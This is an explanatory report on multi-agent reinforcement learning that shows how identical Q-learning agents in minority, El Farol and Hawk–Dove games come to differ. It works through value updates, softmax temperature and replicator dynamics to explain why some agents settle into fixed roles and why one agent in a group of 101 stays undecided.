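# Why identical learning agents end up stubborn or indecisive

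## What does it mean for identical learners to differ?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots and write text. Often several programs learn at the same time, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers call this multi-agent reinforcement learning.

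Programs in such a setting can start with the same design, learning method and reward, and still settle into different, lasting habits. In *Optimal coordination of resources* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), 101 identical learners repeatedly chose between two sides, with a reward for choosing the less crowded one. Fifty settled on one side, 50 settled on the other, and one never settled.

### How one agent learns

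An agent is a program that acts and learns. At each step it is in some situation, called a state, where it takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Its policy, stored in a table or a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over time.

Two people reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each can insist on going first or give way. Two learning agents in their place would meet there repeatedly, starting with no information about which action is better.

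A standard method for such an agent is Q-learning. The agent keeps a value estimate, written Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s: a running guess at how much reward will follow, now and later, from taking that action there. After each action it corrects the guess:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest value estimate among the actions b available in that next state. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The bracket as a whole is the error in the old guess, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects. In words: move the old estimate part of the way towards what just happened plus what now seems likely to follow. *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) gives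 the rule in this form for several agents at once, and adds a detail that is easy to overlook. Only the entry for the action just taken changes. The agent learns nothing about the action it passed up. (Zheng and colleagues use a close variant, which replaces the maximum with an average over the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each.)

Suppose that getting through the door first gives a reward of 1, the learning rate α is 0.1, and both estimates start at 0. Suppose also that each meeting is separate, so later rewards don't count. An agent that insists and gets through first raises its estimate for insisting from 0 to 0.1, and a second success raises it to 0.19. Its estimate for giving way stays at 0 until it tries giving way.

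That is why an agent needs exploration, meaning that it sometimes takes an action it currently values less. One common way to arrange this is the softmax rule, which for the doorway reads:

P(insist) = exp(Q(insist)/τ) / [ exp(Q(insist)/τ) + exp(Q(give way)/τ) ]

The agent divides each value estimate by a number τ, called the temperature, takes the exponential, and gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, while a temperature close to zero makes the agent take the higher-valued action almost every time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, tabulates probabilities at a temperature of 1. Estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55; estimates of 4 and 6 give 0.12 and 0.88; estimates of 3 and 7 give 0.02 and 0.98.

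With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the estimates divided by the temperature. After a single success, the doorway agent has estimates of 0.1 and 0. It insists about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 0.01.

### Learning among other learners

The update rule doesn't refer to the other agent, whose actions affect the update only through the reward and the next state. An agent that learns this way is an independent learner, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as one that runs a single-agent method on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The approach is popular because the alternative is to learn a value for every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with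 five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

The drawback is that each agent's environment keeps changing, because the other agent at the door is learning too. Insisting may earn a reward of 1 for a while and then stop earning it, even though the doorway looks the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes this as the moving target problem and adds that the effect is stronger when agents have less information about each other's policies. The simplest independent learners have no information about them.

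### What "identical" covers

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish agents from algorithms in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm produces agents by setting their initial conditions and learning rules. Patterson and colleagues compare a fully specified algorithm, one whose settings have all been chosen, to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each agent to an individual rat.

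Identical learners, in this sense, are products of one fully specified algorithm that work for the same reward. They share a network design or table layout, a learning rule, and settings such as α, γ and τ. Quite a lot remains open:

- the initial weights of a neural network, which the program usually draws at random (in the independent Q-learning procedure that Murphy lists, each agent gets its own);
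- the exploratory choices, which also depend on random draws;
- the order in which good and bad experiences arrive;
- the partners an agent happens to meet.

Patterson and colleagues divide the sources of variation into "nature", the initial weights, and "nurture", the stream of experience. Both depend on the seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. Some experiments remove the initial differences. Zheng and colleagues set every agent's value estimates to zero, so no agent began with a preference and only chance during play could separate them.

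In this report, identical learners differ when they develop different dispositions. A disposition is a measurable regularity in how one agent acts that persists over many rounds and sets it apart from other agents in the same situation. The idea comes from the study of animals, where biologists call the equivalent "consistent individual differences" or "personality" (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, 2026). A difference in performance is not enough. Patterson and colleagues ran 30 agents from one fully specified algorithm through a simple maze, each alone, and found a large spread in performance. But agents can perform differently without having different dispositions, for instance when two learn the same route but one learns it later.

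Govoni and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning research tends to report the best agent or the average one. An average can hide differences between agents. At the doorway, if one agent always insists and the other always gives way, the pair insists half the time on average, the same as two agents that each decide by coin toss. Govoni and colleagues also consider it unclear whether random action choice alone can reliably produce differences as wide as those in animal populations.

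### A game that treats both sides alike

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the reward each receives for every combination of actions. The doorway is a symmetric game because both players have the same actions, and if they swapped actions, their rewards would swap too. The rules don't single out either player to go first.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) studies two agents that must cross each other's path. Its ordering of the rewards fits the doorway example well. An agent gets the highest reward by going straight while the other gives way. Giving way takes a little extra time and earns a somewhat lower reward. If both go straight, they collide, which is far worse than either. An agent therefore does best to give way when the other goes straight, and to go straight when the other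 gives way. A game in which an agent does best by choosing what the others do not choose is called an anti-coordination game.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The doorway has two obvious equilibria, in which one agent insists and the other gives way. It also has a third, which Murphy's treatment of the game of Chicken illustrates with numbers. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. If both stay, each gets 0. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, the driver who stays gets 7 and the other gets 2. In the third equilibrium, each driver stays with probability one third. Against such an opponent, staying yields an average of 7 × 2/3, or about 4.67, and swerving yields 2 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3, the same amount, so neither driver can gain by changing.

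This random equilibrium is the only one of the three in which the two players behave alike. In the other two, players with identical rules and rewards act in opposite ways. Higher average rewards can't explain why learners end up at these unequal outcomes. In Murphy's numbers, the unequal outcomes give the players 7 and 2, an average of 4.5, while the random equilibrium gives each player 4.67. Whether learners stay at the random equilibrium therefore depends on how they learn, which a list of equilibria doesn't show. If they leave it, they break symmetry, meaning that they stop being interchangeable even though the same rules apply to both.

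The same structure extends to crowds. In the minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly pick one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Because the number is odd, there is always a minority, and the losers always outnumber the winners. Drivers choosing between two roads face a similar choice. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) traces the game to a 1997 model by Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang.

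### Stubborn and indecisive, in numbers

Zheng and colleagues measure an agent's preference by the gap between its two action probabilities. An agent that insists with probability 0.95 and gives way with probability 0.05 has a preference gap of 0.9. The gap runs from −1 to 1, and its sign shows which action the agent favours. They count a preference as strong when the gap is above 0.9 or below −0.9, and as weak when it is within 0.3 of zero.

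The switching rate is the share of rounds in which an agent acts differently from the last time it was in the same situation. It is a simpler measure than the gap, and an observer can calculate it without looking inside the agent. If the agent's policy stays the same and it makes a fresh random draw each round, the expected switching rate is (1 − gap²)/2.

| Preference gap | Probabilities of the two actions | Expected switching rate |
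|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 65% and 35% | 45.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% and 5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 0% |

A stubborn agent has a gap near 1 or −1 and hardly ever switches, while an indecisive agent has a gap near zero and switches about half the time. Writers on the minority game speak of frozen and fickle agents instead. In the original version of that game, an agent holds several strategies, each a table that lists an action for every recent history of winning sides. Yeung and Zhang call an agent frozen if it always uses the same strategy. A frozen agent may well choose different sides on different days, but it always chooses the same side after the same history.

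Any cut-off between frozen and fickle agents is somewhat arbitrary. *Diffusion and localization of relative strategy scores in the Minority Game* (2015) tracks the difference between the scores of an agent's two strategies, which keeps growing in frozen agents but not in fickle ones. When the growth is very slow, a simple threshold at a fixed time separates the two kinds poorly, because an agent that is becoming frozen can look fickle for a long time.

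The preference gap also leaves out how an agent responds to opposition. *Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023) tests this with two agents that must agree on one of two prizes. Both receive the same reward, and they get nothing for each turn they disagree. The test measures how likely an agent is to repeat its choice after a given number of turns of disagreement, when its own information favours that choice by a given margin. In a preliminary trial, agents were more likely to yield the longer their partners insisted, which a single preference gap would not capture.

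All these words describe patterns of action and imply no feelings. Zheng and colleagues call their one unsettled agent "pathetic", but the agent is a table of numbers, and its indecision consists of two value estimates that are both close to zero.

### Two meanings of "stubborn"

"Stubborn" has two meanings in the literature, and the softmax rule shows the difference. An agent's preference depends on its value gap divided by the temperature, so a strong preference can come from a very low temperature or a large value gap.

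Zheng and colleagues use "stubbornness" to mean the effect of a very low temperature, such as the 0.00001 in one set of their runs. At that setting, a value gap of 0.001 is a hundred times the temperature, so the agent takes the higher-valued action practically every time. All agents in the population share the setting, so they are all stubborn in this sense, and the term does little to distinguish one from another.

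Agents with the same temperature can still differ in the firm preferences they acquire, and this is the difference that matters for dispositions. In the run that ended with a single unsettled agent, the temperature was 0.1, and Zheng and colleagues call the other hundred agents "determined". At that temperature, a strong preference by their threshold requires a value gap of about 0.3, which an agent can only build up from rewards.

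The two can look exactly alike from outside. One way to tell them apart is to calculate how the agent would behave at a higher temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a value gap of 0.001 again picks each option about half the time, while an agent with a value gap of 1 still repeats its choice more than 99.9% of the time.

Some exploration rules blur the distinction further. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes its higher-valued action. Murphy's table shows that when this share is 10%, the agent takes the higher-valued action with probability 0.95, whether its two value estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. The preference gap is then 0.9 for every agent that has a preference, so comparing these agents requires looking at their value estimates or at how long the preference lasts.

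"Indecisive" has the same double meaning. At a temperature of 10, all of Zheng and colleagues' agents chose almost at random. At 0.1, only one did, although the hundred determined agents had the same temperature.

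## How do 101 identical learners become 100 stubborn agents and one indecisive one?

The 101 learners play a version of the El Farol bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. In each round, every agent goes to a bar or stays at home, without knowing what the others will do. Agents on the smaller side get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Zheng, Cai and colleagues first described the experiment in *Optimal coordination in Minority Game* (2023) and revised it in 2025.

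### The rules of the bar

An agent's state is the attendance in the last round, a number from 0 to 101 that every agent can see. Each agent's value table therefore has 102 rows with two estimates each, one for going and one for staying at home. All 204 estimates start at 0, and agents make their first moves at random. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so an agent revises its estimates slowly and gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones.

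Suppose 48 agents go in the first round. They are the minority, so each raises its estimate for going, in the row it just used, from 0 to 0.1. The 53 agents at home get nothing, and their estimates stay at 0. The next time that row comes up, each of the 48 will go with a probability of 73% at a temperature of 0.1, while each of the other 53 will still go with a probability of 50%.

That may take a while, because an attendance of exactly 50 occurs in only about 8% of rounds when everyone chooses at random. In one run at this temperature, Zheng and colleagues saw mostly random choices for about 260 rounds, after which the attendance was always 50 or 51.

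Lower volatility means better coordination. Volatility is the average squared distance between the attendance and 50.5, divided by the number of agents. Agents that toss coins have a volatility of 0.25, so the attendance typically misses the halfway mark by about five. The lowest possible volatility, about 0.0025, requires an attendance of 50 or 51 in every round, so that 50 agents win each time, the most the rules allow.

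The outcome depends heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | What the group does | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | About 30% of runs reach the optimum, and the others repeat a cycle of attendances | About 0.25 on average |
| Rising to 0.012 | More and more runs reach the optimum | Falls to 0.0025 |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | Every run reaches the optimum | 0.0025 |
| Above 0.24 | The optimum breaks down or never forms | Climbs above 0.25 |
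| Above about 5 | Agents choose almost at random | About 0.25 |

Most of these figures come from a volatility curve. To produce it, Zheng and colleagues let each group play 50,000 rounds, measured the next 5,000, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

### Fifty go, fifty stay, one loses

The optimum has the same structure whether the previous attendance was 50 or 51. Fifty agents always go, 50 always stay at home, and one goes or stays with equal probability. In the run that Zheng and colleagues follow most closely, the indecisive agent is agent 71.

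If agent 71 goes to the bar, 51 agents are there and 50 are at home, so the agents at home win. If it stays home, the agents at the bar win. Agent 71 loses either way, because whichever side it joins becomes the majority. Each of the other hundred agents wins when agent 71 joins the opposite side, which is half the time.

These rewards determine where the value estimates end up. An estimate stops drifting when it equals the average reward for the action plus the discounted value of what comes next. For a frozen agent, what comes next is more of the same, so:

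Q = mean reward + γQ, and therefore Q = mean reward / (1 − γ)

A frozen agent has a mean reward of 0.5, so the estimate for its usual action settles around 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Agent 71 has a mean reward of 0, so both of its estimates settle at 0. With equal estimates, the softmax rule gives each action a probability of 50%.

A frozen agent sticks with its choice even though it loses half the time. When its estimate is near 5, each win adds about 0.05 and each loss subtracts about 0.05, so even ten losses in a row would lower the estimate only to about 4.5.

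Losing weakens any preference agent 71 happens to have. If it slightly favours going, it goes more often and gets nothing, so it lowers its estimate for going more often than it lowers its estimate for staying. A frozen agent keeps its preference because its favourite action earns enough to keep the estimate for that action high.

The arrangement benefits the group and almost everyone in it. If all 101 agents tossed coins, each would win about 46% of the time. In the optimum, a hundred agents win 50% of the time and agent 71 never wins, which averages to about 49.5%. The unequal outcome is therefore better than the random one, whereas in the game of Chicken the random outcome was better. But each frozen agent gains only about 4 wins per 100 rounds, while agent 71 gives up about 46.

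### Why exactly one agent stays undecided

Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, prove that a minority game with 2k + 1 players has a Nash equilibrium in which k players choose each side and the last one chooses at random. Here k is 50. Agent 71 gets 0 whatever it does, so it cannot gain by switching. A frozen agent gets 0.5 on average by staying on its side. If it crossed over, it would join 50 others and get 0, because it would be in a majority of at least 51.

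Yet the theorem holds whatever odds the last player uses. If agent 71 went to the bar 90% of the time, the agents at home would win 90% of rounds and the agents at the bar 10%, and still nobody could gain by changing. The even odds come from learning, which pushes both of agent 71's estimates to 0.

Learning also rules out some other equilibria. For example, it would be an equilibrium if agent 71 always stayed at home, but the 51 agents at home would then never win, and their preferences would fade. The agents on both sides stay frozen only if agent 71 keeps switching, which Zheng and colleagues call crucial for the stability of the whole pattern.

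Three undecided agents tossing coins, with 49 frozen agents on each side, is also an equilibrium by Kets and Voorneveld's results. But here an undecided agent wins whenever the other two both choose the opposite side, which happens a quarter of the time. It can develop a preference from these wins, which a lone undecided agent never gets.

### The contest for the losing role

The rules don't assign agent 71 its role. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, points out that among the equilibria in which every player sticks to one side, none stands out, so players who can't talk beforehand have no way to pick one. Among the arrangements with one undecided agent, none stands out either. There are about 10³¹ of them, counting the 101 possible losers and all the ways of dividing the other hundred agents into two equal groups. Zheng and colleagues attribute the choice purely to chance, and say the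 loser is the agent whose preference is least firm early on.

In the run with agent 71, the agents took longer to settle than one would guess from the attendance figures. At first there were two losers. Agent 39 was the undecided one after an attendance of 50, and agent 71 after an attendance of 51. Each was firm in the other situation, where it could win.

After an attendance of 50, agent 71 always went to the bar, so it won whenever agent 39 happened to stay home. After an attendance of 51, agent 39 always stayed home, so it won whenever agent 71 happened to go. By luck, agent 39 won more often, and its value estimates grew faster.

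The discount factor explains how this helped agent 39 out of its losing position. After an attendance of 50, neither action brought it any immediate reward. But going raised the attendance to 51, after which agent 39 sometimes won. The discounted value of the next round therefore raised its estimate for going, until it always went. From then on, 51 agents went to the bar after every attendance of 50. Agent 71 was one of them, so it now lost in that situation too. It had the fewest rewards to support its preferences, so it became the undecided agent in both situations.

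During this contest the attendance was already 50 or 51 in every round. A volatility of 0.0025 could therefore come from one permanent loser or from two agents that each lose in one situation, and only a record of individual actions can distinguish the two cases. Zheng and colleagues show such records for single runs. Their averages over 100 runs establish that the group reaches the optimum, but show less about what each agent does.

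Agent 39 also shows why the definition of a stubborn agent includes the words "in a given situation". It had learned to stay at home after an attendance of 51, but it ended up going to the bar after an attendance of 50. Which of these attendances occurs is random, because it depends on agent 71's coin tosses. Someone who recorded only agent 39's actions would therefore see it go at random about half the time, and might well take it for the indecisive agent. In this model, the stubborn agents split into 50 who go and 50 who stay at home separately for each attendance, and an agent can be in different groups after different attendances.

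### What a single mistake does

At any temperature above zero, a frozen agent occasionally takes the action it values less. Suppose the last attendance was 50, and one of the 50 regular bar-goers stays at home by mistake. Then 49 frozen agents are at the bar and 51 are at home. The agent that made the mistake has joined the majority and gets 0. Agent 71 has a 50% chance of going, and if it goes, it is the fiftieth agent at the bar and finally wins.

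Agent 71's estimate for going rises from 0 to 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, this gives it a 73% chance of going after the next attendance of 50. But the regular is back at the bar by then, so agent 71 loses again, and each losing visit lowers its estimate by about a tenth. After five of them, its preference gap is below 0.3, which Zheng and colleagues define as weak. The regular's estimate for going is still near 5, and both agents keep their roles.

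How often frozen agents make such mistakes depends on the gap between their two estimates. The fixed point of 5 gives only one of these estimates. If an agent has never tried its unused action, its estimate for that action is still 0, so the gap is about 5. Zheng and colleagues plot the gaps of all 101 agents at the end of the run on a scale from −5 to 5.

Trying the unused action narrows the gap. A regular that stays at home once gets 0 for that round, but in the next round it can return to its usual action, which is worth about 5, or 4.5 after discounting by one round. The estimate for staying at home therefore moves a tenth of the way from 0 to 4.5, to 0.45. A second try raises it to about 0.86. With enough tries, the estimate would approach 4.5 and the gap would shrink towards 0.5, the average reward the agent gives up by deviating once.

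The calculation is a simplification, because a mistake can also lead to an attendance of 49 or 52, for which the agents may have learned less. But it puts the gap between about 5 for an action never tried and about 0.5 for one tried often. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a gap of 5 practically never makes a mistake, and one with a gap of 0.5 does so in 0.7% of rounds. At a temperature of 0.24, an agent with a gap of 0.5 makes a mistake in 11% of rounds.

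### Too little randomness

Agents that never make mistakes don't coordinate best. At a temperature of 0.00001, a single win fixes an agent's action in that row for a long time. Once most agents have preferences in the rows that come up, each attendance determines the next. Attendance can take only 102 values, so the sequence soon starts to repeat. In one run, the first cycle formed within 50 rounds.

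Many cycles eventually break. An agent that wins nowhere in the cycle gets no reward to maintain its preferences, and the estimate for its current action shrinks by up to a tenth each time it uses the row. Starting from a gap of 0.1, it needs at least 87 visits before the gap is as small as the temperature and the choice becomes uncertain again. When the agent then switches, the attendance changes, the other agents land in unfamiliar rows, and the cycle breaks. In the same run, Zheng and colleagues show such reorganisations after about 1,800 and 3,650 rounds. By round 48,000 the group was in a lasting six-round cycle.

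A cycle is stable only if every agent wins at least once during it, so stable cycles, unlike the optimum, have no permanent loser. But attendance strays far from 50.5, and fewer agents win in total. If 30% of runs reach the optimum and the average volatility across all runs is about 0.25, the runs that end in cycles must average about 0.36, which is worse than if the agents chose by tossing coins.

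A little more randomness helps groups reach the optimum. Zheng and colleagues find that the share of actions that go against an agent's own table grows roughly in proportion to the temperature. They ran 500 groups for 100,000 rounds at each of several low temperatures. Cycles of seven or eight rounds were common at 0.00001, rarer at 0.004 and almost gone at 0.008. From 0.012 on, no cycles remained and every group reached the optimum.

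They explain this with an analogy from physics. Each cycle is like a hollow on a hillside, where a ball can come to rest without reaching the bottom. At the right temperature, random actions shake the ball out of these hollows but not out of the deepest one, which is the optimum. The analogy fits what happens to individual agents. A cycle depends on a precise sequence of attendances, so a few unexpected actions can disrupt it, whereas the optimum recovers from a mistake because both the agent that made it and the loser go back to what they were doing.

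Groups find the optimum fastest at a temperature of about 0.034. They take longer at lower or higher temperatures, although the end result is the same up to 0.24.

### Too much randomness

At a temperature of 0.26, just above the upper limit, one group reached the pattern of 50, 50 and 1 after about 1,000 rounds and then lost it. Zheng and colleagues describe a cascade that begins when some frozen agents deviate by chance. The undecided agent then occasionally wins and may settle on a side. The other agents no longer reliably win half the time, so their preferences weaken and they deviate more.

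The shrinking value gap probably adds to this. Every deviation raises the agent's estimate for the action it normally avoids, which makes the next deviation more likely. At a temperature of 0.26, an agent whose gap had shrunk to 0.5 would deviate in 13% of rounds, so a hundred such agents would produce about 13 deviations per round. The pattern can survive one deviation at a time but is unlikely to survive 13. Zheng and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it suggests why a group can hold the pattern for a while and later lose it under the same settings.

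At a temperature of 0.5 the pattern never forms, and volatility is higher than it would be if the agents tossed coins. Some agents still acquire strong preferences, which last about a hundred times as long as weak ones at this temperature. At any given moment, the agents with strong preferences are unevenly divided between the two sides, and this raises the volatility.

Suppose 20 agents firmly prefer going, 12 firmly prefer staying at home, and the other 69 toss coins. The average attendance is then 54.5, four above the halfway mark. The coin tossers alone would produce a volatility of 0.17, and the constant excess of four adds another 0.16, for a total of 0.33. If all 101 agents tossed coins, the volatility would be 0.25. A partial split is worse than none because the frozen agents, those with firm preferences, don't balance each other and the undecided ones don't make up the difference.

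Zheng and colleagues call this anti-coordination, meaning coordination worse than chance (the term is unrelated to anti-coordination games). They distinguish it from the herding in the original minority game, where many agents crowd onto one side because they use the same strategy tables. Above a temperature of about 5, strong preferences disappear along with the imbalance, and the volatility returns to 0.25.

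### Does the result depend on the details?

The other two learning settings, the learning rate and the discount factor, also matter. Zheng and colleagues varied them together at a temperature of 0.1. Groups reached the optimum when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the results were worse than coin tosses. Groups coordinated partially at settings in between.

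The fixed point makes it plausible that stubbornness in this model requires agents that forget slowly, and that it gets much of its strength from the weight they give to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0, a frozen agent's estimate would hover around 0.5 instead of 5. If the learning rate were 0.9, one loss would erase nine tenths of that estimate, and a disposition would be unlikely to survive ordinary bad luck.

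Group size makes less difference, as the temperature ranges for the different outcomes stayed almost the same with up to 1,001 agents. However, volatility outside the favourable range may depend on group size. The scale on the plot for different group sizes goes up to 2.5, compared with 0.35 on the plot for 101 agents alone, which suggests that large groups can do far worse than coin tossers when the temperature is outside that range.

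The same trap could also arise if the bar's capacity weren't half the population. If the bar held 60 people, for instance, 60 agents could always go, 40 could never go, and the last would either overfill the bar by going or miss a good evening by staying at home.

An even number of agents can split equally, so the game needs a rule for ties. Zheng and colleagues used 100 agents and a rule that 50 people at the bar is not too many, and again found one agent that always lost. The other 99 froze into unequal groups, with 50 preferring one action and 49 the other.

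What the agents can observe may be more important. In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence meets minority game* (2018), Q-learners also came close to the optimum, but large swings in attendance kept interrupting their progress. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the agents' limited information, because they saw only their own past actions and not the attendance. That may not be the whole explanation. Once the pattern is in place, an agent that goes to the bar after an attendance of 50 and also after 51 makes no use of the difference, so knowing the attendance probably matters more for finding the optimum than for staying there.

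The learning rule matters too, since the same review mentions learners that adjust their action probabilities directly and coordinate without splitting.

Zheng and colleagues name two main limitations. The minority game is a toy model, and they would like to see experiments with people and versions closer to real allocation problems. They also have no theory of the dynamics. Whitehead proved in 2008 that sorting, the long-run division into agents that always go and agents that never do, occurs under a different learning rule. For the Q-learners at the bar, the limits of 0.012 and 0.24 were measured in simulations. The fixed point gives the values that the agents' estimates approach once the roles exist, but not how likely a group is to get there or how long it will take.

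## Why does a tiny difference between two learners grow?

Nobody has yet derived the dynamics of the bar, which has 101 agents and 102 possible attendances, but a few lines of algebra give the dynamics for two agents in one situation.

In the earlier doorway example, each agent gets a reward of 2 if both give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the one that insists gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both insist, each gets 0.

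Biologists call this the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to study why fighting animals often hold back. Two animals want a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it and a dove doesn't. Two doves get V/2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all of V. When two hawks fight, the winner gets V and the loser loses C, so they average (V − C)/2. Setting V = 2 and C = 4 and adding 1 to every reward gives the doorway rewards.

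### Each lean encourages the opposite lean

Let x be the probability that the first agent insists, and y the probability that the second one does. Insisting earns the first agent 3(1 − y) on average, and giving way earns it 2(1 − y) + y. The gain from insisting is the difference:

3(1 − y) − [2(1 − y) + y] = 1 − 2y

The first agent does better by insisting if the second insists less than half the time, and by giving way if the second insists more than half the time. At exactly half, both actions earn 1.5, so the first agent has no reason to change. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the game's random equilibrium, which we call the even state, is x = y = ½.

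Suppose the first agent happens to insist 51% of the time. The second agent then earns 1.47 by insisting and 1.49 by giving way, so it learns to give way slightly more often. As a result, the first agent earns more by insisting than by giving way, so it insists even more often and the difference between them grows.

If both agents lean the same way, the feedback corrects them. When both insist 51% of the time, each does better by giving way, so both move back towards 50%.

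### How fast the difference grows

The speed depends on the learning rule. A simple one comes from evolutionary biology, where the replicator equation describes how more successful strategies spread through a population. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, define it this way: a strategy's share grows, in proportion to its current size, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. For a learning agent, the share becomes the probability of an action. The doorway game then gives

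x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

where x′ and y′ are the rates at which the probabilities change. The factor x(1 − x) slows an agent down as it approaches certainty. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, analyses equations of this form for two separate populations that only meet each other.

Close to the even state, write x = ½ + u and y = ½ + v, where u and v are small. Then x(1 − x) is about ¼ and 1 − 2y equals −2v, so u′ = −v/2. In the same way, v′ = −u/2. Adding and subtracting these two gives

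(u + v)′ = −½ (u + v)

(u − v)′ = +½ (u − v)

The sum of the deviations shrinks at rate ½, and their difference grows at rate ½. A difference of 0.001 becomes 0.001 × exp(t/2) after t units of time, and reaches 0.5 when t is 2 ln 500, or about 12.4.

This slightly overstates the speed, because growth slows as the agents become more certain. Under the full equations, if the agents start with equal and opposite leans, the difference takes 12.7 units to reach 0.5 and 15.3 to reach 0.9. The size of the initial difference has little effect on these times. Making it ten times smaller adds only 4.6 units, and a difference of one in a million reaches 0.5 after 26.5.

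Under these equations, the agent that insists more at the start always ends up insisting. Suppose one agent starts by insisting 90% of the time and the other 89.9%. Both insist too much, so both drop towards 50%. The small difference survives the drop and then grows, until the first agent always insists and the second always gives way.

Hofbauer proves more generally that the growth rates at a mixed equilibrium of two separate populations come in pairs of opposite sign, like the +½ and −½ here. If deviations shrink in one direction, they grow in another, so a mixed equilibrium can't attract all nearby states.

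At the doorway, the split raises the average reward from 1.5 to 2, although the agent that gives way drops from 1.5 to 1. That agent can't do better by changing only its own behavior, since insisting would now earn it 0. The feedback can also produce a split that lowers the average reward, as in Murphy's version of Chicken. There, the gain from staying on course is 1 − 3y, and a difference between the drivers grows at rate ⅔.

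### One policy for both agents

If both agents use the same policy, x always equals y. The two equations become one:

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

When two agents share one policy, there is no difference between them to grow. The policy's probability of insisting rises when it is below ½ and falls when it is above ½, so it settles at ½. Two separate learners move away from that state.

Each copy earns 1.5 there, although two agents that always gave way would earn 2 each. Learning doesn't move the shared policy to always giving way, because each update improves an agent's response to its partner's current policy, and insisting earns 3 against a partner that always gives way.

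Hofbauer and Sigmund describe the same equation for a single population, where it leads to a stable coexistence of two types. In a population, an average of ½ can mean that every animal mixes hawk and dove or that half are hawks and half are doves, but two copies of one policy can reach that average only by mixing.

People in a laboratory behave much as the two versions of the theory predict. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had volunteers play a Hawk–Dove game in continuous time, in 120-second periods. When the players were all in one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people played across two populations, they moved clearly towards the unequal outcome, though not necessarily all the way, with one side playing hawk and the other dove. The rewards were the same in both conditions, and only the matching changed.

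Many real encounters fall between these cases. Benndorf, Martinez Martinez and Normann give the example of traders who deal with both their own village and visitors. If a share k of an agent's meetings is with its own group, the gain from insisting in the doorway equations becomes 1 − 2[kx + (1 − k)y], where x is now the average of its own group and y is the average of the other. Near the even state, the difference between the groups grows at rate ½ − k, so they separate only if more than half of all meetings are with the other group.

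### Enough exploration keeps the agents alike

The replicator equation leaves out exploration. With the softmax rule from the doorway example, an agent's value gap g (its estimate for insisting minus its estimate for giving way) fixes its probability of insisting:

ln( x / (1 − x) ) = g / τ

Suppose later rewards don't count and the agent keeps moving g towards the current gain 1 − 2y, at the learning rate α. Combining the two, and counting time in units of τ/α rounds, gives

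x′ = x(1 − x) [ (1 − 2y) − τ ln( x / (1 − x) ) ]

and the same for y with the roles swapped. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) sets out the derivation for any number of actions. The new term is zero at x = ½ and otherwise pulls the agent back towards ½, more strongly at higher temperatures. The pull exists because the agent gradually forgets old rewards. A preference lasts only if new rewards keep supporting it.

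Near the even state, the difference between the agents now grows at rate ½ − τ, where τ is the temperature. Differences therefore grow when the temperature is below ½ and die out when it is above ½, leaving both agents indecisive. This agrees with the stability formula that *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives for all games of this size. The paper also proves that at any positive temperature the smooth equations always lead to a resting point rather than an endless cycle.

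The critical temperature is in the same units as the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten would raise it from ½ to 5. It also depends on the game. For Murphy's Chicken, the same formula gives about 0.73, and just above that temperature both drivers stay on course about 42% of the time.

Below the critical temperature, the agents end up at opposite distances from ½. Let m = 2x − 1, which is the preference gap of the agent that insists more. At the resting point the pull of the rewards balances the pull of exploration, so that

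m = tanh( m / 2τ )

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The equation always has the solution m = 0, the even state. Below τ = ½ it has two more, one for each way of assigning the roles:

| Temperature | One agent insists | The other insists | Expected switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.49 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
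| 0.45 | 76% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.40 | 86% | 14% | 25% |
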